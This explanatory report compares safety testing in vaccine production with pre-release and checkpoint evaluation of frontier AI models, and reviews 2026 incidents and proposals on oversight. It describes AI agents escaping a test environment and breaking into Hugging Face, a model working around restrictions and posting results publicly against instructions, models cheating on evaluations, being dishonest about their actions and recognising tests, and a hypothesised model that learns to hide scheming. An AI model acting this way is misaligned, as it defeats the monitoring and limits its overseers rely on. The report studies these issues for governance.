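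None of the contaminated doses reached the public, according to McKnight's Senior Living, so the quality checks protected patients even though they did not prevent the waste. But the checks were vulnerable to concealment. KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds* reports that, according to the committees, Emergent hid evidence of problems from FDA inspectors in February 2021, six weeks before it reported the contamination of 15 million doses. Emergent said it had been forthcoming with the FDA. Ford and Sterman's chip engineers hid known flaws too, but a factory that deceives a regulator may also get a dangerous product released.

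The rush to expand production explains only part of the loss, because Emergent made the last 135 million doses after a shutdown in which it was supposed to have fixed the plant. The failures delayed production as well as wasting materials, and Johnson & Johnson had to cut its worldwide production target for 2021 from a billion doses to 500–600 million.

### Side effects too rare for a trial

A trial can miss a side effect because it ends too soon or because it includes too few people. The two-month rule addressed only the first problem. If a side effect occurs at a rate $r$ per dose, the chance that a trial with $n$ doses reveals at least one case is about

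$$1 - e^{-rn}.$$

Early US reports put anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, at 11.1 cases per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. At that rate, a trial that gave two doses each to 20,000 people would have a 36 percent chance of including even one case. A 95 percent chance would require about 270,000 doses. Longer follow-up would have made little difference, since more than 70 percent of the reported cases began within 15 minutes of vaccination. The trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines, which made a case less likely.

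The FDA therefore required companies seeking authorisation to plan active safety monitoring of people vaccinated after release. When anaphylaxis cases appeared, it warned of the risk in the vaccines' fact sheets and advised anyone who had reacted severely to the first dose not to take the second.

On 13 April 2021, 45 days after Janssen's vaccine was authorised, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing its use while they reviewed six cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a side effect that affects one recipient in a million, a trial would have to vaccinate about three million people. Monitoring can find such an effect, but only after it has harmed someone. A pause then protects only people who have not yet had the vaccine, because a clinic cannot remove a dose the way the Pentagon can retrofit an aircraft.

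## Safety evaluation of AI models whose training is not finished

AI companies often have a model tested while they are still training it, so the evaluators may report on a version that nobody outside the company will use. By contrast, Moderna settled the genetic design of its vaccine in January 2020, so its phase 3 results applied to the doses the public later received. In AI development, training is the upstream stage and safety evaluation the downstream one. A bad evaluation result may also send work back upstream by leading the developer to train the model further.

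### From training to release

A large language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released that February, describes post-training that included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer.

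A developer saves checkpoints of a model during training, which ends when the developer freezes the model. Anthropic calls these checkpoints snapshots. It tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 with safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the final release candidate. The helpful-only snapshots show what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

Developers often release a frozen model as part of a larger system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes classifiers, separate programs that can block a dangerous request or pass it to the older Opus 4.8. The complete system scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures of behaviour, because Opus 4.8 is less well behaved. Anthropic still considered the system safer, since the older model is also less capable of helping with something dangerous. Developers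 can't test a complete system like this until both the model and its classifiers exist.

Other tests can start earlier, though they differ in how long they take to repeat. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, estimates that developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days. Testing whether a model removes a particular obstacle to, say, building a weapon takes a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulating most of an attack with human participants may take too much effort to do for every model.

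In Krishnan and colleagues' terms, an automated benchmark has low sensitivity because evaluators can easily rerun it on a new checkpoint, while a trial with human participants has high sensitivity. Evolution is harder to judge. The Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning, and that final capabilities are hard to extrapolate from early snapshots.

### How long outside evaluators get

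METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks in 2025. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July and had preliminary results by 1 August, six days before the release. These dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled and miclchen spot-checked. The list is weak evidence on its own, but its entries on two outside groups' tests of Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card.

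Three weeks was long by earlier standards. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that the increased access had helped METR evaluate the model more meaningfully than past ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a company with at least nine outside testers, none of which had more than three weeks of continuous access before a release.

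The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had three working days to test an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. It found no instance of the model sabotaging AI safety research when working as a company's research assistant. The model refused to help with safety research in 26 percent of interactions, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.5. AISI tried only a limited number of scenarios and warned that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test. When shown two conversations and asked which was a test, Opus 4.6 answered correctly 80 percent of the time.

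Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received two checkpoints of Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January, less than two weeks before the release on 5 February. It found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. The system card includes a summary, co-written by Apollo, that advises readers not to treat this testing as evidence for or against the model's safety. Anthropic did not need Apollo's approval to release the model.

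The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to miclchen. METR had only about 15 business days with GPT-5, and AISI had three days with Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the wording is unclear about whether each outside tester should get 20 days or whether the developer's own testing counts towards them. Anthropic itself ran most of the tests on Opus 4.6 and spread them over the model's training.

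The table adds some later models.

| Model | Evaluator | Version tested | Time, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Checkpoints | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | Early snapshot | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints | Under 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Final checkpoint | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | AISI | Pre-release checkpoint | |
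| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AISI | None | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | AISI | Pre-release version | |

METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, so later training was not a concern, but it still could not reliably measure the model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) put the time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust.

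Access also became less dependable. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first model for which Anthropic bypassed AISI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes it as the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards and is available for general use. Later in September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to demand access and relies on the companies' goodwill.

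Outside testing still continued. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September and done in partnership with the developer. AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in mid-November. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the model took just over five hours to complete a simulated attack on a company network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing.

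AISI published that result on 1 December, about two weeks after the release. AISI had tested the model without the usual safeguards, on an undefended network. OpenAI responded that the released model had stricter safeguards than the tested version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The test therefore measured what the model could do, but not how easily a member of the public could get it to attack a network.

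### How long a checkpoint result stays valid

Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on tests of cyberattacks or autonomous work. For its final assessment of these capabilities, it therefore used the highest score that any snapshot had reached. This can overstate the danger if later training made the model worse at a task, but it makes Anthropic less likely to miss an ability that one snapshot happened not to show.

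The highest score is less useful for judging behaviour, because later training may have corrected the fault. For example, earlier snapshots of Opus 5 were more condescending towards users than the final version. Anthropic retested the final version in an automated audit with about 3,200 investigations per model and found it was still slightly more condescending than the comparison models. The early result overstated the fault in the final version, and Anthropic needed the retest to learn how much remained.

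Retesting by outside evaluators is less well documented. AISI later confirmed that its findings on Opus 4.6 appeared to hold for the final version, but the system card does not explain how AISI checked this. For Opus 5, AISI reran its tests on the released versions of the comparison models, but its summary does not mention rerunning them on the released version of Opus 5.

That could matter, because some of these results vary widely between models. In one test, AISI gave each model the record of a task in which it had already started to compromise safety research. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1 percent), compared with 13.6 percent for Mythos 5. These are different models, not checkpoints of the same one, but they show that differences in training can change such a rate a great deal. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*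 that AISI published technical guidance in October on gaps that arise during training and evaluation.

Evaluators can reduce the need to repeat tests by leaving a margin for change. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and operating beyond human control. Three months later, it found no risk-critical changes to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's design, training incentives, tools or access, and judged the model to be such an incremental improvement. Like the oversized storm drain in the study by Bogus and colleagues, this approach works only while changes stay within the margin.

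Some testing tools also remain usable when the model changes. Anthropic used a single snapshot of Opus 4.6, taken during post-training, to build a tool for identifying concepts inside the model. It then checked that the tool's accuracy was stable on other snapshots, so it did not have to build a new tool for each one.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical project, safety tests take 20 days, and the evaluators start them 10 days before the developer freezes the model. Until the freeze, they test the checkpoint they received at the start, then they run the remaining tests on the final version. If every early result still applies, they finish 10 days after the freeze, instead of the 20 days it would have taken if they had started then.

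If later training changes the model enough that they have to repeat a share $r$ of the early tests, the repeats take $10r$ days and the overlap saves

$$10 - 10r = 10(1-r)$$

days.

| Share of early tests to repeat | What evaluators do | Tests end after the freeze | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No repeats needed | day 10 | 10 |
| 30 percent | Repeat them | day 13 | 7 |
| 50 percent | Repeat them | day 15 | 5 |
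| 100 percent | Repeat them | day 20 | 0 |
| 50 percent | Skip the repeats | day 10 | 10 |

Skipping the repeats always saves the full 10 days, but the skipped tests then never cover the effects of the last 10 days of training. Any fault that a repeat would have caught becomes an escaped flaw when the developer releases the model. The developer can still truthfully report 20 days of testing, so a rule that only sets a minimum number of testing days would not prevent this.

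The saving also depends on which tests come first. Suppose that 10 of the 20 days go to tests of scientific knowledge, 10 percent of which would need repeating, and the other 10 days go to tests of behaviour, 80 percent of which would need repeating. Starting with the knowledge tests saves nine days, while starting with the behaviour tests saves two.

However, the quickest order may leave too little time to correct faults. Suppose the behaviour tests reveal a fault that takes four days of extra training to fix, and half of the completed tests must then be repeated. If the evaluators start early and find the fault on their third day, the developer can fix it before the freeze without delaying the release. If they wait until the model is frozen and find the fault on the last of their 20 days, the release slips by 14 days, four for the training and ten for the repeated tests. A developer that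 expects such faults may do better to run a short set of behaviour tests early and plan to repeat all of them.

### What early and final tests each provide

Early tests give a developer more time to act on the results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they can help a company plan its safeguards and may reduce total testing. They also show evaluators which tests need improvement. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100 percent on one set of cyber tasks, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. Less than two weeks before the model's release, Apollo discovered that it needed new experiments. Access to an earlier checkpoint might have given it time to develop them.

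More time before the freeze can also make the tests more reliable. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to fix the software used to evaluate Opus 4.6 itself. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence its results, although it did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. Developers could do more of these fixes with an earlier checkpoint, when staff have more time to check the changes.

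Testing a series of checkpoints can reveal things that testing only the final version cannot. GPT-5.6 Sol had obvious faults, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported them. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because training might have taught that model to hide them. It believes an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot check for this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. If a fault disappears between two checkpoints, evaluators therefore need to know what the developer changed before they can count it as fixed.

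The argument for testing the final version is that it is the one people will use. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test models both before and after adding safeguards. It illustrates this with two older models, GPT-4o and o1, which both correctly answered 70 to 75 percent of questions on potentially dangerous chemistry. But when Bowen and colleagues reworded the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. An evaluator who tested only the models' knowledge would have rated them about equally dangerous.

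Tests of raw ability can start on a checkpoint without safeguards, but tests of the safeguards have to wait until the developer has finished building them. If a test reveals most faults late, as with the diesel engine, a clean early result does not mean the model has passed. The strongest plan therefore uses both kinds of test and repeats any early test whose result later training could plausibly have changed. A release gate would need to specify both the tests and the version of the model that must pass them. Even then, it would not cover harm that occurs while the company is still training the model or using it internally.

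### Safety and speed in models of an AI race

Some models of competition between AI developers treat safety work as a direct loss of speed. In a simple version, a developer with capability $c$ that puts effort $s$ into safety makes progress of

$$c - s,$$

and the developer with the most progress wins. Each developer can then gain on its rivals by cutting $s$, so competition makes everyone less careful.

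In the worked example, this model would subtract all 20 days of testing. With overlap, the tests delay the release by only $10 + 10r$ days after the freeze. More generally, if $E$ days of tests can run on checkpoints before the freeze and $F$ days have to wait for the final version, the delay is

$$F + rE$$

instead of $E + F$. A developer that overlaps 20 days of tests and has to repeat 30 percent of the early ones can release its model 13 days after the freeze. A rival that freezes its model on the same day and then runs only 13 days of tests releases it at the same time. The first developer has tested more thoroughly without losing any ground.

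Early tests can speed up a project. If they catch the fault in the example before the freeze, they prevent a 14-day delay. A model that subtracts every hour of safety work cannot represent this saving.

But overlap also gives developers a less visible way to cut corners. A hurried developer could run all the planned tests on a checkpoint and skip the repeats on the finished model. When half of the early results are out of date, this saves five days without reducing the reported days of testing. A race model with a single quantity for safety could not represent this shortcut, because it would only show the developer running fewer tests. A more realistic model would let developers choose how many tests to run and how many to repeat, and would make the second choice hard for rivals and regulators to observe.

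Subtraction is a better approximation when testing and training compete for the same resources, as the two tasks do in Joglekar and colleagues' model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers of frontier models have separate teams for assessment and development, so engineers do not have to stop training a model to test it. Both teams still need computing power, and if that is scarce, testing before the freeze can slow training.

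## Safety problems found during AI training and internal use in 2026

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, for example to write code and run experiments. If staff start using a model before evaluators have found its faults, evaluation is the upstream stage and internal use the downstream one, much as flight testing was upstream of F-35 production. Further training of a model that hasn't been tested enough is also downstream. In 2026 OpenAI interrupted training, internal use or a release several times because of problems it had not found sooner.

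| What OpenAI stopped | Why | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to a long-running model | Unwanted actions during internal use | Limited access resumed some weeks before 20 July |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | A break-in by its agents in July, and Astra's hacking ability | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Went ahead on 28 August |
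| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet in September | Resumed on 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | OpenAI planned more training from the same base model |

### A model built to work for long periods

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it submitted its results to a public website, despite instructions to report them only on an internal channel. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on.

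OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, so the company paused access. It turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because steps that each look harmless can together produce a result no user would approve.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. The evidence is modest because OpenAI gave no figures and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. In the several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

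The pause could not undo all the effects of the model's public submission. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other people had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries. This caused no harm, but it shows that even limited internal use can affect people outside the company.

An earlier test might have found the problem. OpenAI's evaluations suited models that work for shorter periods, and the company now thinks tests should match the length of real tasks. The public submission happened during an internal evaluation, so a long test could bring out this kind of behaviour. But OpenAI does not say whether that evaluation came before or after staff started using the model. Earlier models had rarely been so persistent, so OpenAI's evaluators may also have had little reason to look for the problem.

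### The Hugging Face break-in and the August delays

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the environment to contain them.

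On 7 August OpenAI also paused some work on Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. Early evidence suggested Astra might be able to attack well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

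OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. As of 18 August, when this was published, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure environments. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

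It is hard to tell how much the pause delayed Astra's release, because OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand and the 27 days between 7 August and the release include work it would have done anyway. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to discard any training, since it called the large run "planned" in August but described restarting it in September. Most of the disclosed delay was spent waiting for engineers to rebuild the training environment, which is closer to starvation than to rework.

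OpenAI wrote of "great cost" but gave no total. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of the delay and the damage to Hugging Face.

OpenAI could probably have discovered the danger sooner. After the break-in, it built a simulated version of the hacking test with decoy targets. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. Behavior that frequent is easy to find with the right test. OpenAI designed this one with hindsight, but it apparently already had a warning, because the long-running model had got around limits on outside access.

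OpenAI also had safeguards that it did not use everywhere. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run that used tools. Based on retrospective tests, OpenAI believes that the product safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the break-in, though this is the company's assessment of its own safeguards. OpenAI had started a hazardous test before making sure the environment was secure.

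Evaluators found signs of Astra's hacking ability during development, and further tests confirmed it before the release. Because evaluation ran alongside development, OpenAI was able to strengthen the safeguards before customers had access.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause alone does not show whether earlier tests would have found the problems. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks as well, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company made this decision independently of any safety incidents. The six weeks therefore should not be counted as a delay caused by late discovery.

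### The September pause

About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October.

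During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and setup mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The company had kept a few internet connections after July for purposes such as logging, and Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that provided one. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its most capable models without any internet access for the time being.

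This is the clearest case of a company going ahead before it had finished testing. The search found many weaknesses within 11 days, so a similar search before 28 August would probably have found some of them. OpenAI also knew the method already, since it had tested its defences in August and was investing in continuous attacks by its own models. But it is unclear how thorough the August tests were. The configuration error that caused the incident may also have arisen later, in which case no test in August could have found it.

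OpenAI's statement in The Tribune describes no route to the internet that agents could easily have used without the monitors detecting them. An agent that exploited one of the weaknesses found in the search would therefore probably have set off an alert.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused that month.

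Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model so far and singled out how well it stayed within its authorised scope. Its successor lost some of that improvement, which OpenAI would have missed if it had relied on the earlier model's results.

Internal tests kept the model from being released to the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision not to release it as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it would have to redo some of the later training but not the pre-training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. That interval doesn't measure the delay, because the newer model may contain other improvements that would have taken time anyway.

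If the model gradually became less honest during training, OpenAI could have found the faults sooner by regularly testing checkpoints, which could have saved some of the work. Earlier tests would have found nothing if the change came near the end. OpenAI has not published the checkpoint results that would show when the change happened.

### Whether to test before internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that companies should test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. Crash-testing cars before sale makes sense because they mainly endanger the people who buy and use them, but a powerful AI model can harm the public before anyone buys it. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals while working inside the company.

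METR also pointed out that training is less reversible than use. A company can end the risks of internal use by switching the model off, but someone could still steal the stored model. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast what a model could do before training it, and to avoid training one that their safeguards could not handle. It still considered tests before public release necessary.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, made a similar argument after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him as saying that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. The break-in supports his point about timing, since the agents were undergoing a safety test when it happened. For the same reason, testing earlier would not have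 been enough without a secure place to do it.

OpenAI drew a different lesson from the long-running model. It argues for iterative deployment, or expanding access in steps, because no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Under this approach, a few people first use the model under close monitoring, and the company turns any failures into new tests before giving more people access. The long-running model is reasonable evidence for this, since OpenAI reports that improving on tests derived from real failures also led to safer behaviour in use.

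These positions are partly compatible, because METR's minimum applies to widespread use and OpenAI began with limited use. They conflict if even a small trial could cause serious harm. Iterative deployment works well when the first failures are small, visible and reversible, but it offers less protection if a model can do lasting damage before anyone intervenes or hides its failures until it has wider access.

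OpenAI has since moved closer to METR's position. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied risk assessments to publicly released models but only "in some cases" to internal use. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release. It acknowledged that the new requirements slowed releases.

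### Outside assessment of training runs

Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine how a company trained a model as well as the finished model. Its main concern is scheming, which it defines as a model covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developers. Tests of the final version could miss scheming if the model can recognize when to behave well and evaluators cannot understand its reasoning. Scheming might be easier to detect in an earlier checkpoint.

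In the scenario Apollo considers most likely, a model learns during long tasks that pretending to share its developers' aims earns more reward. At first the pretence is difficult, so the model reasons about it in writing. With practice it no longer needs to, so the written evidence disappears before training ends. As partial support, Apollo cites reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that, as training continues, their models reason more about how they will be graded.

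Apollo's author is very uncertain about this scenario, but thinks it somewhat more likely than not that scheming, if it arises, would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards. Nobody has yet found such a schemer in ordinary use, so nobody knows how well the proposed tests would work. The incidents of 2026 do not settle the matter. The long-running model openly described some of its unwanted actions in its comments and reasoning, so these could be found without searching for hidden goals.

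The proposal has three levels of access:

| Assessment | What outsiders examine | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | The model's behaviour and reasoning at several points in training | A warning sign that later disappears |
| Data inspections | Training examples, tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the behaviour |
| Process reviews | A record of problems the developer saw and how it responded | Whether repeated corrections merely hid a fault |

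Process reviews would help address METR's worry that training can teach a model to hide its faults, which even complete access to the training data might not reveal. For example, a developer might keep adding reassuring examples until the model's alarming reasoning disappears. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a similar danger for future models that keep learning during use. If such a model also learns from its tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

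Apollo expects its assessments not to delay releases, because they can run alongside training. Suppose assessors need ten days to report on a checkpoint and have a 20 percent chance of finding a fault that forces the developer to return to that checkpoint. A developer that waits for the report always loses ten days, while one that keeps training loses two days on average, because it loses the ten days only if the assessors find such a fault. The developer should therefore keep training if schedule is the only concern.

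That changes if the flawed checkpoint has affected other work in the meantime. Developers use models to produce training data and grade other models, so one bad checkpoint could cause rework in several projects. The model could also harm someone during those ten days. These are the main reasons to make the developer wait, and an assessment that only runs in parallel does not address them.

Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in companies adopting them. Developers already look for ordinary training faults and know their own systems better than Apollo does, so Apollo does not claim that the assessments would pay for themselves by catching those faults.

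### Safety cases before further training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further than parallel assessment by proposing to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledges that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI, so it treats safety cases as a long-term aim.

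IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover how to train a model for good behaviour, contain it and monitor it. Under the guidelines, several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run. Training should stop automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. Companies should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, which would help them identify what needs rework.

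In the earlier example, this would make the developer wait the ten days. But a veto helps only if managers are willing to use it, and they also want the training to succeed. OpenAI proposes to hold the managers in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. The critic thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto, and would treat an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it.

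The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to internal or public use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's November procedures cover those stages with separate safety reviews. The company was using safety cases by then, but that does not show how convincing they were or whether one had ever stopped a run.

### What earlier testing costs

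Evaluators were already short of time before releases, and testing several checkpoints would take more time. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection with a usage limit. Harder tests are also expensive. One evaluation company said a realistic hacking test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely. If a company had no spare capacity, work limited by that computing power would take about 20 percent longer.

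Deeper access could expose a company's secrets. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that a visitor could remember and repeat in a sentence. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting what leaves them, but it mostly has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect ideas. Apollo suggests first giving access to old training runs, or to the data between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

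OpenAI and two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, tried some of these terms in a pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could examine internal code and documents, but only on OpenAI's devices and premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. This protected secrets but prevented outsiders from judging the full findings. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the review, so the findings described a version that was already changing.

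False alarms also disrupt work. OpenAI's monitoring rules require staff to stop an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a serious violation and the monitor wrongly raises such an alert in 1 percent of the others. Staff would then investigate about 100 false alarms for each real one, which could take up to 50 hours. A less sensitive monitor would interrupt less work but might miss the violation. OpenAI made its first safeguards for the long-running model deliberately cautious and later reduced unnecessary interruptions. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

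Testing whether an environment can contain a capable model is itself dangerous, because it requires letting such a model try to escape. OpenAI's guidelines allow these tests with checkpoints from current training runs, but only after a safety analysis. Using decoys and cutting off internet access makes the tests safer but may make them less realistic. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, warned in Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

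A company that counts only its own delays may still test too little. Suppose a check takes three days before each run, and without it one run in ten causes an incident that stops training for 14 days. Even a perfect check would prevent only 1.4 days of delay per run on average. The chance of an incident would have to exceed about 21 percent for the check to save time overall. But an incident can also harm outsiders. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

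Competition adds to the problem, because a company that pauses loses ground if its rivals continue. InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common standards around the start of December. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each agreed capability threshold. This could reduce the disadvantage of taking precautions, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce the thresholds. Its preferred measure of capability, how well a model predicts text, is also hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture some improvements in reasoning.
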